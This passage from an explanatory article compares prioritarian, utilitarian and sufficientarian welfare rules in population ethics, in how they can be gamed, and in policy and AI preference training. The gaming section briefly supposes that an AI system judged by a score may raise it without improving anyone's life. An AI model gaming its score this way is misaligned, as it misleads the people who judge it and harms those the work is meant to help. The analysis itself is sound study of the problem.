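The square-root rule thus ranks the second population higher, although it has only a fifth as much wellbeing. Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, calls this the super-repugnant conclusion. The rule gives the most weight to the first units of wellbeing in each life, and every new life adds more of these units. Creating a person with a wellbeing of 10 adds 3.16 to the square-root total, but raising an existing person from 10 to 20 adds only 1.31.

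The effect appears even in small populations with no miserable lives. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis, 2022) compares five people at wellbeing level 100 with ten people at 49. The smaller group has more total wellbeing, 500 against 490, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the larger group. The square-root rule still ranks the larger group higher, by 70 to 50.

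Holtug once thought that these results made the utilitarian sum more plausible than prioritarianism for changing populations, but later changed his mind because of lives below zero. The square root has no real value there, so take the exponential form with β = 0.1 and add 1 to make g(0) = 0:

g(w) = 1 − e^(−0.1w)

Under the sum, eleven people at −1 are worse than one person in agony at −10, but under this g it takes seventeen. Creating one person at 10 and another at −10 leaves the sum unchanged but lowers the prioritarian total, and it takes about 2.7 lives at 10 to make up for one at −10. Many people think that preventing a miserable life matters more than creating an equally happy one. Some go further and think that happy lives add no value at all. Holtug objects that it would then be better for everyone to stop having children, since at least one future child will have a life worth not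 living.

These are advantages for a prioritarian, but they don't make 200 billion lives at level 1 a better prospect than 10 billion at level 100.

Adler tentatively accepts the conclusion. He argues that each of the extra people has a claim to exist, because even a life at level 1 is slightly better for them than not existing, and that enough small claims can outweigh ten billion large ones. He compares a life with non-existence by asking whether a fully informed, self-interested person would prefer that life to not existing. Broome denies that a life can be better or worse for somebody than never existing. If Broome is right, people who are never created have lost nothing, and Adler's defence fails.

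### Averages

The simplest way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to divide the total by the number of people. Average prioritarianism uses

(g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) / n

and ranks ten billion people at 100 above any number at 1. But it also favours the disappearance of the person at 1 from the original four, since the average square root rises from 2.11 to 2.48.

An average can also improve when people with terrible lives are born. If the only person alive is at −10, adding another at −5 raises the mean to −7.5, and the average under the exponential g rises too. Yet the new life is bad for the person who has it and helps nobody. Averages also violate separability, so they face the Egyptology objection.

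Some theories behave like a total when the population is small and like an average when it is large. The online survey *Population Ethics* calls these variable value theories. One family multiplies an average by a factor f(n) that depends on the population size n.

### Critical levels

Another remedy keeps the total but requires a new life to reach a level c, above zero, before it counts as an improvement:

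(g(w₁) − g(c)) + … + (g(wₙ) − g(c))

When the number of people, n, is fixed, subtracting c from each person's wellbeing lowers every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If n can vary and c is 5, each person with a wellbeing of 1 lowers the score, so a population of such people, however large, can't rank above ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100.

The standard objection is that the rule can rank adding a person in agony above adding people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. With c = 5 and no extra weight for the worse off, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 15, while adding four people at 1 lowers it by 16. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't prevent this result, but it can raise the number of people needed to produce it. Under the exponential g with β = 0.1, it takes eight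 people at 1 instead of four.

Bossert and colleagues note that these rules lead to the repugnant conclusion if c is zero or below, and to the sadistic conclusion if c is above zero. Variable value theories of the f(n) type can't avoid both conclusions either. A critical level of 5 also brings back the first problem in this section. After subtracting 5 from each person's wellbeing, the plain total for (1, 4, 6, 9) is 0, and it rises to 4 when the person at 1 is removed.

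*The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, examines views that replace the single critical level c with an interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 5, adding a person at 1 is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as adding nobody. This seems an honest response to uncertainty about the value of c, but it leaves many decisions about population unresolved.

A sufficientarian can combine a critical level with the threshold θ. In the simplest version of Bossert and colleagues' two-score rule, the critical level enters the second score:

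first score: sum of g(w) − g(θ) over everyone below θ

second score: sum of g(w) − g(c) over everyone at or above θ

Here c can't be lower than θ. Suppose θ were 5 and c were 4, so that adding somebody at 4 made no difference. Adding somebody at 4.5 would then count as an improvement below the threshold, which has absolute priority over any improvement above it. So (4, 4.5, 6) would rank above (4, 6, 6), although the second person is worse off and nobody is better off.

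With a threshold of 5, creating a million people at 50 and one at 4.9 is worse than creating nobody, because the person at 4.9 lowers the first score. Bossert and colleagues prove that rules of this type avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion only if θ is zero and c is above zero. But "enough" then means only a life that isn't bad, and the objection to absolute priority still applies at zero. In Francis's example, sparing one person a pinprick that would take them just below zero takes priority over sparing trillions of people far greater harms.

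Maximin and leximin also avoid both conclusions but, like the mean, they rank a world of one person at 101 above a world of ten billion people at 100.

### Leaving out people who might not exist

Many people think morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. This suggests applying the prioritarian formula only to people who exist in both of the outcomes under comparison:

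sum of g(w) over everyone who exists in both

The wellbeing of the 200 billion people at level 1 then gives no reason to create them, just as the agony of 200 billion people would give no reason not to create them.

Adler shows that the restriction also makes the ranking circular.

| Person | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | doesn't exist | 1 | 4 |
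| Sally | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Y is better than X because Jane doesn't count and Henry is at 6 instead of 5. Z is better than Y because Jane exists in both, and (4, 4) is better than (6, 1) under any prioritarian rule. But X is better than Z because Jane again doesn't count and Henry is at 5 instead of 4.

Counting only people who exist in all three outcomes would break the circle. Jane would then never count, and Y would be best even if her wellbeing in it were −100.

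Holtug considers a mixed rule that is prioritarian about people who exist in both outcomes and utilitarian about everyone else. It counts future people, but can still produce circular rankings because it gives the same wellbeing different weights in different comparisons.

### Confining priority to fixed populations

Parfit proposed a more modest restriction. In 2004 he suggested "quarantining" the problems of changing numbers, and in 2012 he wrote that when different people would exist in different outcomes, "we need other principles". The formula then stays the same but doesn't apply when the population changes. He compared this to the way people keep theories that work well for finite amounts of happiness even though those theories can't handle infinite amounts.

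Francis argues that judgements about fixed populations can't be kept separate from judgements about cases where the number of people changes, because the first have consequences for the second. Francis assumes one extra principle, Mere Addition, which is that adding people whose lives are worth living never makes an outcome worse.

1. Two people at 49 are better than one at 100 and one at 1. This is a fixed-population judgement, which the square-root rule supports by 14 to 11.
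2. By Mere Addition, one person at 100 and one at 1 are not worse than the person at 100 alone.
3. Suppose the person at 100 alone were at least as good as two people at 49. By the first step, that person alone would then be better than one at 100 and one at 1, which contradicts the second step.

So one person at 100 isn't at least as good as two people at 49, even though the one person is better off than either of the two and has more wellbeing than both combined. The same argument works if we replace each person with ten billion people.

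A prioritarian could reject Mere Addition, but not for the egalitarian's reason, which is that the person at 1 creates a gap of 99. Prioritarians don't object to gaps, and the new life is worth living. They could appeal to a critical level above 1, but Francis gives another example that avoids this reply. Two people at 500 are better than one at 1,001 and one at 100, and few people would say that adding an excellent life at 100 makes an outcome worse. So one person at 1,001 isn't at least as good as two at 500.

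By a related argument, Francis derives the sum itself for lives at or above zero. Compare (4, 6, 9) with one person at 19.

1. The single person is at least as good, on the principle that a smaller population is at least as good if everyone in it is equally well off, nobody in the larger one is better off, and its total is no lower.
2. (4, 6, 9) is at least as good as (19, 0, 0), because transfers from the better off to the worse off lead from the second to the first.
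3. (19, 0, 0) is not worse than one person at 19, because adding lives at zero does no harm.

All three must therefore be equally good, as must any populations with equal totals. The first step is the weakest. It also implies that one person with a wellbeing of 1,000 billion is at least as good as ten billion people at 100, which many who dislike the repugnant conclusion would find at least as hard to accept.

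Parfit's analogy with infinite amounts would support limiting prioritarianism to fixed populations if every theory had the same problem when the number of people changes. Francis replies that the utilitarian sum never prefers a larger population with less total wellbeing, so this is a particular weakness of prioritarianism. But utilitarians avoid it only by accepting the repugnant conclusion, and Francis concedes that preferring a smaller total shared among more people isn't clearly less plausible than that.

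Parfit restricts prioritarianism to choices in which the same people exist under every option, which also leaves a prioritarian with little to say about the long term. A climate or housing policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody who exists under one option would exist under the other. Adler applies the usual formula without difficulty when only the identities change and not the numbers, but Parfit's restriction excludes even those cases.

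## How can each rule be gamed, and how does it respond to faulty data?

Most of the examples so far assumed that the wellbeing levels were accurate. In practice, the levels often come from people who know that their answers may bring them help, and who may therefore misreport how they are doing. The agency or AI system that acts on the answers may also have a reason to raise the score without improving anybody's life much, if others judge it by that score. Honest mistakes in the data can also change which option a rule ranks highest.

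### How much one report can change

A rule's sensitivity to false data depends on how much its score changes when one person's reported wellbeing rises slightly. For the power form of prioritarianism, the slope of g measures this change.

| Score | Change per unit when a report at level w rises slightly |
|---|---|
| Sum | 1, for everybody |
| Prioritarian, power form | w^(−γ) |
| Rank-dependent | the weight of that person's place in the order |
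| Minimum | 1 for the worst-off person, 0 for everyone else |
| Headcount | 0, unless the report crosses the line, which changes the count by a whole person |
| Total shortfall | 1 below the line, 0 above it |

In a population of a million, one report that is wrong by a point moves the mean by a millionth of a point but can move the minimum by the full point. Anyone can become the worst-off person in the data by reporting a low enough level. Prioritarian rules fall in between. When γ is 2, a small error in a report at level 1 has 81 times the effect of the same error at level 9.

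This difference also matters for privacy. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) design ways of distributing aid under "differential privacy", which limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the results. Their methods hide the effect of any single record by adding random noise to statistics. If the statistic is the share of a group of N people who are doing well, one record moves it by only 1/N, so a little noise is enough. But one person at 0 makes both the minimum and the product of everyone's levels 0. (The product ranks positive levels the same way as the sum of logarithms.) Enough noise to hide that person's record would also hide the minimum itself. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore start with the sum and leave the minimum and the product to future work.

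### Which lie pays?

Suppose an agency has one grant and two applicants. Frank's wellbeing is 2, and the grant would raise it to 4. Eve's is 6, and the grant would raise it to 7. With accurate data, every rule in the next table gives the grant to Frank, except the headcount, which ranks the two equally because neither would cross the line at 5. If Frank is honest, Eve can get the grant by telling the following lies.

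| Rule | Lying only about her level | Lying only about her gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | impossible | above 2 |
| Prioritarian, γ = ½ | below 0.31 | above 3.2 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | below 1 | above 6 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | below 1.56 | impossible |
| Rank weights 3 and 1 | below 1.5 | above 6 |
| Leximin | below 2 | impossible |
| Headcount below 5 | from 4 to just under 5 | impossible |
| Total shortfall below 5 | impossible | impossible |

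If Eve and Frank are competing for a grant, Eve gains nothing under the utilitarian rule by pretending to be miserable, because only the size of her benefit matters. Under prioritarian rules, understating her wellbeing can win her the grant, and the more priority the rule gives the worse off, the smaller the lie has to be. Under leximin, the limiting case, she only has to claim a level slightly below Frank's, however little the grant would help her.

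Under the headcount, Eve does better with a more moderate claim. If she reported a level of 1, the grant would appear to leave her below the line, and the agency would have no reason to choose her. Total shortfall is harder to exploit here because she would have to lie about both her level and her gain, reporting a level below 3 and a gain above 2.

Officials can expose a lie about how badly off someone is more easily than a lie about how much that person would gain. Payslips or a medical examination may contradict a claim to be badly off. A claim about a gain compares what will happen with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for one person. Lies told to influence the utilitarian sum are therefore harder to check than lies told under leximin, but lying is more tempting under leximin because a small lie can decide the outcome.

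### Lying to a system that learns from people

Similar incentives arise when developers train an AI system on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a model learns from their choices to score responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method, in its ideal form, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response a high score if people usually prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

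Annotators can't state the size of a gain in such comparisons, but they can still exaggerate it. Suppose three people prefer response X to Y and Y to Z, while two prefer Y to X and X to Z. If each response scores a point for every comparison it wins, X gets 8, Y gets 7 and Z gets 0. If the two who like Y best falsely claim to prefer Z to X, X falls to 6 and Y wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way, and concludes that developers have to consider manipulation when designing how they collect feedback.

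*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods built to maximise the sum or the minimum are also open to manipulation. In its first example, policy a gives two people 0.5 each, while policy b gives the first person 0.75 and the second nothing. Policy a has the higher sum, 1 against 0.75. But if the first person falsely reports that policy a is worth nothing to them, its reported sum falls to 0.5, so policy b is chosen and the first person gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

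Their second example differs only in that b is worth 0.375 to the second person. Maximin favours a, where the minimum is 0.5. The same lie lowers a's reported minimum to 0, so b wins again. The lie worked under the sum by tripling the first person's apparent gain from b, whereas it works under maximin by making that person look very badly off under a.

In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, the first of two options benefits everybody except one person, who gets a tiny benefit from the second. This person can get the second option chosen by claiming to care intensely about a feature that only that option has and that nobody actually values. Almost all the available wellbeing is then lost. The example depends on each of the others caring so little that one extreme claim outweighs all of theirs combined.

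### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method that learns from k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

The proof relies on theorems by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite from the 1970s. If a voting rule is strategyproof, it must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or hold a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite option, worth 1 to them and nothing to anybody else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone, for a total of 99. Following any one person, even a randomly chosen one, produces a total of 1. Choosing between two fixed options doesn't help either, because there may be many possible compromises and the pair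 may not include the right one.

This is a worst case, and following a randomly chosen person's preferences does no harm when everyone agrees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains that under any strategyproof method, each person in effect gets their favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. People can't improve their own menu by lying, so they have no reason to choose anything but their true favourite.

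The paper proves that two methods meet this condition when a person's benefit is the sum of what they get from many separate decisions. One follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. The other holds a vote on each decision and counts only which way each person leans, so exaggeration has no effect. But the vote also ignores how much each person gains or loses, so it can reject decisions that would raise total wellbeing. If a decision gives one person 3 units and takes 1 unit from each of two others, the total rises by 1, but a majority votes against it. Such votes also ignore how well off each person is, so they can't give priority to the worse off.

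Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the values that people place on each feature of the system's behaviour. Somebody whose value is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and reporting a value below the median can only lower it. The method requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. It is only approximately strategyproof because it must estimate people's values from a limited number of comparisons, but the bound on what anyone can gain by lying roughly halves when they provide four times as many comparisons.

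The result of taking the median provably approaches the best possible sum as the number of people grows, if the median is close to the average. That is plausible when values are spread symmetrically. But if 51 people value a feature at 1 and 49 value it at −10, the median is 1, although adding the feature lowers total wellbeing by 439. These mathematical results don't show how often real annotators lie or how well they would do it.

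### Raising the score cheaply

An agency can game a rule even when everybody answers honestly. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's wellbeing, so many tiny gains can count as much as a few large ones. Suppose the agency sends good news to a million people just before a survey, and each person's rating rises by 0.1 points for a day. The total rises by 100,000 points, as it would if 20,000 people's ratings each rose by 5. Even an agency that pursues only lasting improvements has a reason to look for people who are easily pleased, because their ratings rise the most per dollar.

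Under a strongly prioritarian rule, altering the lowest records raises the score most. At γ = 2, changing one record from 0.5 to 1 adds more to the score than raising another person from 1 to any higher level. Under maximin, the agency may only need an excuse to discard the lowest answer as a mistake. Doing so raises the minimum just as the person's disappearance would, but the person still exists and is no better off.

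The headcount gives an agency a reason to help people just below the line first, as option C showed. The agency can even do this by taking from people further down, because someone who falls from 3 to 1 was already in the count. That loss would add to the total shortfall.

Whoever chooses the alternatives in a comparison can also influence the result. In the example with five annotators, adding a slightly worse copy of response Y gives Y 12 wins and X 11, so Y overtakes X even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They also warn that strong optimisation can magnify small errors, because a small gap in the learned scores can greatly change how often the system gives each response.

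### When the errors are innocent

Now suppose that nobody lies and everyone's true wellbeing is 6, but each report contains a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the reports are between 5 and 7. The table shows the expected scores.

| Score | True value | 1,000 reports | 1 million reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
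| Average square root | 2.45 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Rank-weighted average (squared probabilities) | 6 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| Minimum | 6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Share below 5 | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Average shortfall below 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

High and low errors cancel out in the mean. The average square root falls by less than 1%, because downward errors lower it slightly more than upward errors raise it. The rank-weighted average falls by over half a point, because the errors add apparent inequality. These effects stay the same size as the population grows.

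The minimum falls as the number of reports grows, because a larger population is more likely to include somebody with an extreme error. An agency could raise the expected minimum from 2.8 to 3.5 by surveying 100 people instead of 1,000. Leximin would also direct help to whoever had the largest downward error. If the agency interviewed that person again, it could expect an answer of about 6 and report a recovery of more than 3 points, even if it had done nothing.

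Maximin also makes real improvements hard to detect. If a policy raised all 1,000 people from 6 to 6.5, the lowest reported score would fall between the surveys before and after it about one time in seven, while the mean would almost never fall. A prioritarian rule with a very high γ has much the same weakness, because at γ = 10 it gives a report of 2.8 about 2,000 times the weight of a report of 6.

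The sum's advantage disappears when errors have a common cause, because averaging removes only errors that cancel out. If everybody in one region rates their life a point too high out of politeness, that region's mean is a point too high, however many people answer.

### Defences

Audits are the most direct remedy for lying. If an agency checks one claim in twenty, liars come out ahead on average unless the penalty is more than 19 times what they stand to gain. Most welfare offices couldn't impose such a penalty, so they would have to check more often or concentrate on suspicious claims. Under leximin they can concentrate on the lowest reports, but the utilitarian sum gives every report the same influence, so there is no obvious place to look. Auditing low reports misses people who say they are fine when they aren't.

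Some organisations can't audit at all, such as developers who collect feedback from anonymous users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that these developers can't rely on contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers, and proposes filtering and weighting the feedback statistically instead.

Checking also uses money that could have helped people. In one version of Jacobsen and Kohli's model, an agency must pay to learn how well off each person is. Suppose its budget could help a tenth of the population. If measuring one person costs at least 90% as much as helping one, choosing recipients at random offers just as good a worst-case guarantee as measuring individuals.

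Another defence is to replace people's ratings with facts that others can verify. Basili and colleagues assume such facts are available when they define who has enough, and their result on honest voting covers only where to set the threshold. Objective measures make it harder to exaggerate misery, but they leave out much of what matters, as income did for Ada. People can also change the facts to qualify for help, for example by turning down work to stay below an income limit.

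Agencies can also target groups instead of individuals. Jacobsen and Kohli study a method that helps everyone in the groups where the smallest share of people are doing well. In a village of 500, one false answer changes this share by only 0.2 percentage points, so an individual has little to gain by lying. A whole village could still agree to lie. The method also gives aid to well-off villagers and misses poor people elsewhere, but Jacobsen and Kohli find that it still does better than individual targeting when budgets are small, data is expensive, average wellbeing is low, groups are very unequal and individual wellbeing is hard to predict. Privacy protection alone doesn't provide the same defence against lying, because it limits how much a person's record affects other people's aid, while individual targeting has to let the record affect that person's own aid.

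The natural repair for maximin is to discard the most extreme low reports and average the next lowest, instead of using the minimum. In the noise example, discarding the lowest 1% and averaging the next 4% gives about 4.1 in any large population. This is still well below the true level of 6, but it is stable, so an agency can compare it between years. However, the discarded 1% may include the people who really are worst off, whom maximin is supposed to put first. Asking each person four times and averaging their answers reduces the noise without discarding anyone. If the errors are independent, this raises the expected minimum among 1,000 people from 2.8 to 4.4.

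An agency can score options by several rules at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives methods that maximise the sum subject to a limit on how much any individual or group may lose. An agency that inflates the sum with a million tiny gains would still have to protect the people at the bottom. But a limit on harm creates a new incentive to lie, because anyone can block an option by claiming it would hurt them too much.

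Using several rules doesn't stop Eve either. If she claims to be at 1.9 and says the grant would raise her to 5, she beats Frank under every rule in the table of lies. But she has to understate her level by more than 4 points and claim triple her true gain, and an auditor is more likely to notice lies that large than a claim to be slightly worse off than Frank.

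## What has happened where these rules were put to use?

Adler and Norheim acknowledge that prioritarianism had not had much influence on governments by 2022. The way the United Kingdom counts gains in life satisfaction fits this pattern. In *The Green Book 2026*, the government's manual for comparing policy options, HM Treasury asks officials to estimate each option's value to UK residents, including its effects on their wellbeing. Under its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on wellbeing, analysts may convert these effects into money and add them to a cost-benefit analysis when the evidence is good enough.

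The usual unit is the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the guidance recommends a standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

This standard value is the same whatever level a person starts from, so it reverses the ranking in Layard and Oparina's example of two equally expensive policies. Their median weights favour raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 over raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9. At the standard value, the first policy is worth £13 million and the second £19.5 million if the gains last a year. An official can still argue for helping the people at 2, because the Green Book treats distributional effects as part of social value.

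The economists Frijters and Krekel (2022), in slides on the New Zealand Treasury's website, suggest ranking policies by how many WELLBYs they produce per unit of public money. They say this gives social life and the environment far more weight than traditional cost-benefit analysis does. Their method changes what a government counts, but a WELLBY still has the same weight whoever gains it.

In *The misery equation*, Dolan (2024) proposes that governments maximise "equity weighted WELLBYs" instead. The weights would reflect how much priority society wants to give to people with the worst experiences of life, the lowest life expectancies, or both. These can be different people, so a government would have to decide whether to base the weights on the present year or the whole life.

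Health services have come closer to prioritarian practice. When Norway and the Netherlands decide which treatments to fund, they consider how ill the patients are compared with people who wouldn't receive the treatment. Adler and Norheim note that neither country tries to trace how all the effects and costs fall on different groups. In 2014, a group advising the World Health Organization recommended priority for the worse off and protection against financial risk as criteria alongside cost-effectiveness, previously the organisation's main criterion. In these cases "worse off" mostly means less healthy, so a rich patient with a severe illness can come before a poor one with a mild illness.

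### Twenty-five groups and one safety policy

Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024), compares the rules in a simulation of policies that reduce the risk of death. The population has 25 groups of equal size, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five US income levels. Each policy lowers the average risk of dying in the current year by 1 in 100,000, and either protects everyone equally or mainly protects the youngest or the poorest groups. Everyone pays either the same amount or the same percentage of their income.

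In this model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is the sum of the logarithms of their income in each year they live. The prioritarian rule is the ex post version with γ = 2. The table also includes, for comparison, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the monetary value of the effects to each person. It shows the highest average cost per person at which the policy still passes under each method.

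| Who is protected | Who pays | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Cost-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | same amount each | $48 | $78 | $91 |
| Everyone | same share of income | $77 | $159 | $91 |
| The youngest | same amount each | $71 | $178 | $132 |
| The youngest | same share of income | $108 | $360 | $132 |
| The poorest | same amount each | $32 | $98 | $15 |
| The poorest | same share of income | $51 | $201 | $15 |

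A policy that protects the poorest and costs everyone $40 passes under the prioritarian rule but fails under the other two methods. At $25, it also passes under the utilitarian rule. For a given cost, the utilitarian and prioritarian rules both rank protecting the youngest first. The utilitarian rule then ranks protecting everyone equally above protecting the poorest, while the prioritarian rule ranks protecting the poorest higher.

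The acceptable cost is 1.6 to 3.9 times as high under the prioritarian rule as under the utilitarian rule. The people saved would otherwise die early with low lifetime wellbeing, so their gains get more weight than the losses of those who pay, most of whom will live long lives.

The next table shows how much each method values the same small reduction in risk for different people, relative to its value for a low-income 60-year-old.

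| Person | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Cost-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, low income | 2.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Age 20, top income | 5.7 | 5.4 | 44.6 |
| Age 60, low income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Age 60, top income | 2.3 | 0.7 | 18.4 |

The utilitarian sum usually favours the poor when a government distributes money, but it favours the rich when the government reduces risks of death, because each extra year of a rich person's life contains more wellbeing. Cost-benefit analysis favours the rich far more strongly, because a rich person also loses less wellbeing for each dollar spent on safety. At γ = 2, prioritarian weights reverse the utilitarian preference for saving the rich, but a lower γ may only reduce it.

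The prioritarian rule also gives the young more priority than their remaining years alone would justify. In a case Adler quotes from Bognar, a doctor has one dose of a drug that can give ten more years of life to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If those years would be equally good, the total wellbeing is the same whichever patient gets the drug. The ex post and ex ante prioritarian rules both favour the 20-year-old, who has had much less life. Public health scholars call this the "fair innings" principle.

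These results come from hypothetical policies and a simplified model in which each person earns the same amount every year and spends it immediately. Using the logarithm also requires choosing the income at which a year of life adds no wellbeing. That choice affects all the figures because it determines how much wellbeing a person loses by dying.

### What preference training adds up

Developers who train language models on human feedback also combine many people's judgements, often without choosing a rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method resembles a Borda count of the annotators' comparisons, so it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, as many do, the method instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win.

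According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the trained model serves each person as well, on average, as one that answers every question by following a randomly chosen annotator. This holds if people's preferences depend linearly on the features of a response and the training questions resemble those the model will get in use. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore decides how much weight different people's preferences receive.

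A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons how to score responses. In practice, it has to score every possible response with one limited set of parameters, and this can violate even the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others, who constructed cases where every annotator prefers one response but the reward model scores the other higher. This can happen because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others better can mean getting a unanimous preference wrong.

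Preference training also measures preferences rather than wellbeing. Annotators say which response they prefer, and people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to one that would do them more good. In this literature, "welfare" means how far a system satisfies people's preferences, so the "worst-off" person is the one whose preferences it satisfies least, even if that person's life is going very well.

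### The sum, the product and the minimum

The utilitarian sum requires knowing how strongly people feel, and pooled choices may not show this. In the usual statistical model, a person who values response X d units more than response Y chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose one person gains 10 units from X and two others each lose 1.1. X then wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although it adds 7.8 units in total.

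Halpern and colleagues survey results on how much this can reduce satisfaction. Suppose each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If each annotator makes only one comparison and η is large, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible sum, which is a tenth when η = 20. The standard method guarantees at most about half as much.

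Other objectives need still more information. One is Nash welfare, the product of everyone's values. When all values are positive, it gives the same ranking as a prioritarian sum with γ = 1. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two responses have equal sums, but the first has a higher product and a higher minimum. The table shows this example alongside two other populations.

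| Population | Value of X | Value of Y | X wins | Sum | Product and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 for all | 2 for all | 50% | tie | tie |
| Divided over Y | 2 for all | 3 for half, 1 for half | 50% | tie | X |
| Divided over X | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for all | 50% | tie | Y |

With one comparison per person, the three populations produce the same data, so no method can choose correctly for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. The second comparison helps because it shows which choices come from the same person. In the simplest case, annotators answer the same question twice. Indifferent people repeat their earlier answer half the time, while people who favour either response by one unit do so about 61% of the time. Another result shows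 that asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal almost everything. The time people take to answer also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

But no number of choices between X and Y alone can distinguish the last two populations, because the differences in value are the same in both. The product and the minimum also depend on levels, which need a common zero point. The result on two comparisons depends on assuming one. In its models, a response's value is a weighted sum of its features, so a response with none of them is worth zero to everybody. Richer questions don't remove the need for a common zero point, and leximin has the same difficulty when only gains are comparable.

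Researchers had begun building such objectives into training by 2024. That year Huiying Zhong and colleagues analysed methods that learn several parties' preferences separately and then combine them by the sum, the product or leximin. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues divided annotators into groups with different preferences and trained a model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst.

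The choice of objective can also determine whether a system should randomise. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that narrows many items to a shortlist from which a person chooses. They prove that an algorithm that maximises the sum never randomises its shortlist. Randomising over rankings of the items gives an average of their totals, so always using the best ranking does at least as well. But the algorithm sometimes has to randomise to make every type of user better off than they would be without it. A fixed shortlist may always favour the same people, just as giving Carlie the 80 for certain denies Dave the chance he would have with a coin toss.

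### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tests several objectives on people's choices in four settings. In the first, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, making about 400 choices each. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients of donated food. In the third, which had the most annotators, 2,387 people compared chatbot responses. The fourth uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident.

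The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their choices, then calculated how well different systems would satisfy them. The table shows how often the estimates correctly predicted choices the researchers had set aside, and how much of the highest possible sum is lost by following a randomly chosen person.

| Choices about | Correct predictions | Loss from following a random person |
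|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where majorities are narrower. This also applies to standard preference training when annotators answer consistently and each is equally likely to judge any given question. These losses are far smaller than the worst case, in which following a random person can lose almost all of the possible sum. The estimate for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted preferences are right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the estimates may make people look more divided than they are.

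On the chatbot data, maximising the sum, standard training and following a random person all leave some annotators worse off than if the system chose between responses by tossing a coin. The researchers therefore require the system to keep every annotator's satisfaction from falling below a chosen floor. Maximising the sum under this condition is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets just enough extra weight to reach it. Setting the floor as high as possible gives maximin.

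The floor protects the people at the bottom but lowers average satisfaction, and the loss grows as the floor rises. A small number of annotators account for most of this loss, and everyone else would be better off if the designers removed them from the data. Leximin has a more severe version of this problem, because one person who is hard to help can use up a whole budget.

The rules apply here to the people who made the choices. In the kidney data, the sum measures how far a system satisfies the respondents' views about who should get a kidney. The patients' wellbeing doesn't enter the calculation, so protecting the worst-off respondent may do nothing for the sickest patient. The comparison between respondents is also doubtful. In the statistical model, more consistent answers register as stronger preferences, so somebody who answers carefully may count for more in the sum than somebody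 who cares just as much but makes more mistakes.

### Whose feedback to collect

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a prioritarian formula to an earlier stage of training. Developers can save money by having an AI system predict which responses different people would prefer, but its predictions are worse for some people than for others. The study is about whose true preferences developers should collect if they can afford to collect only some.

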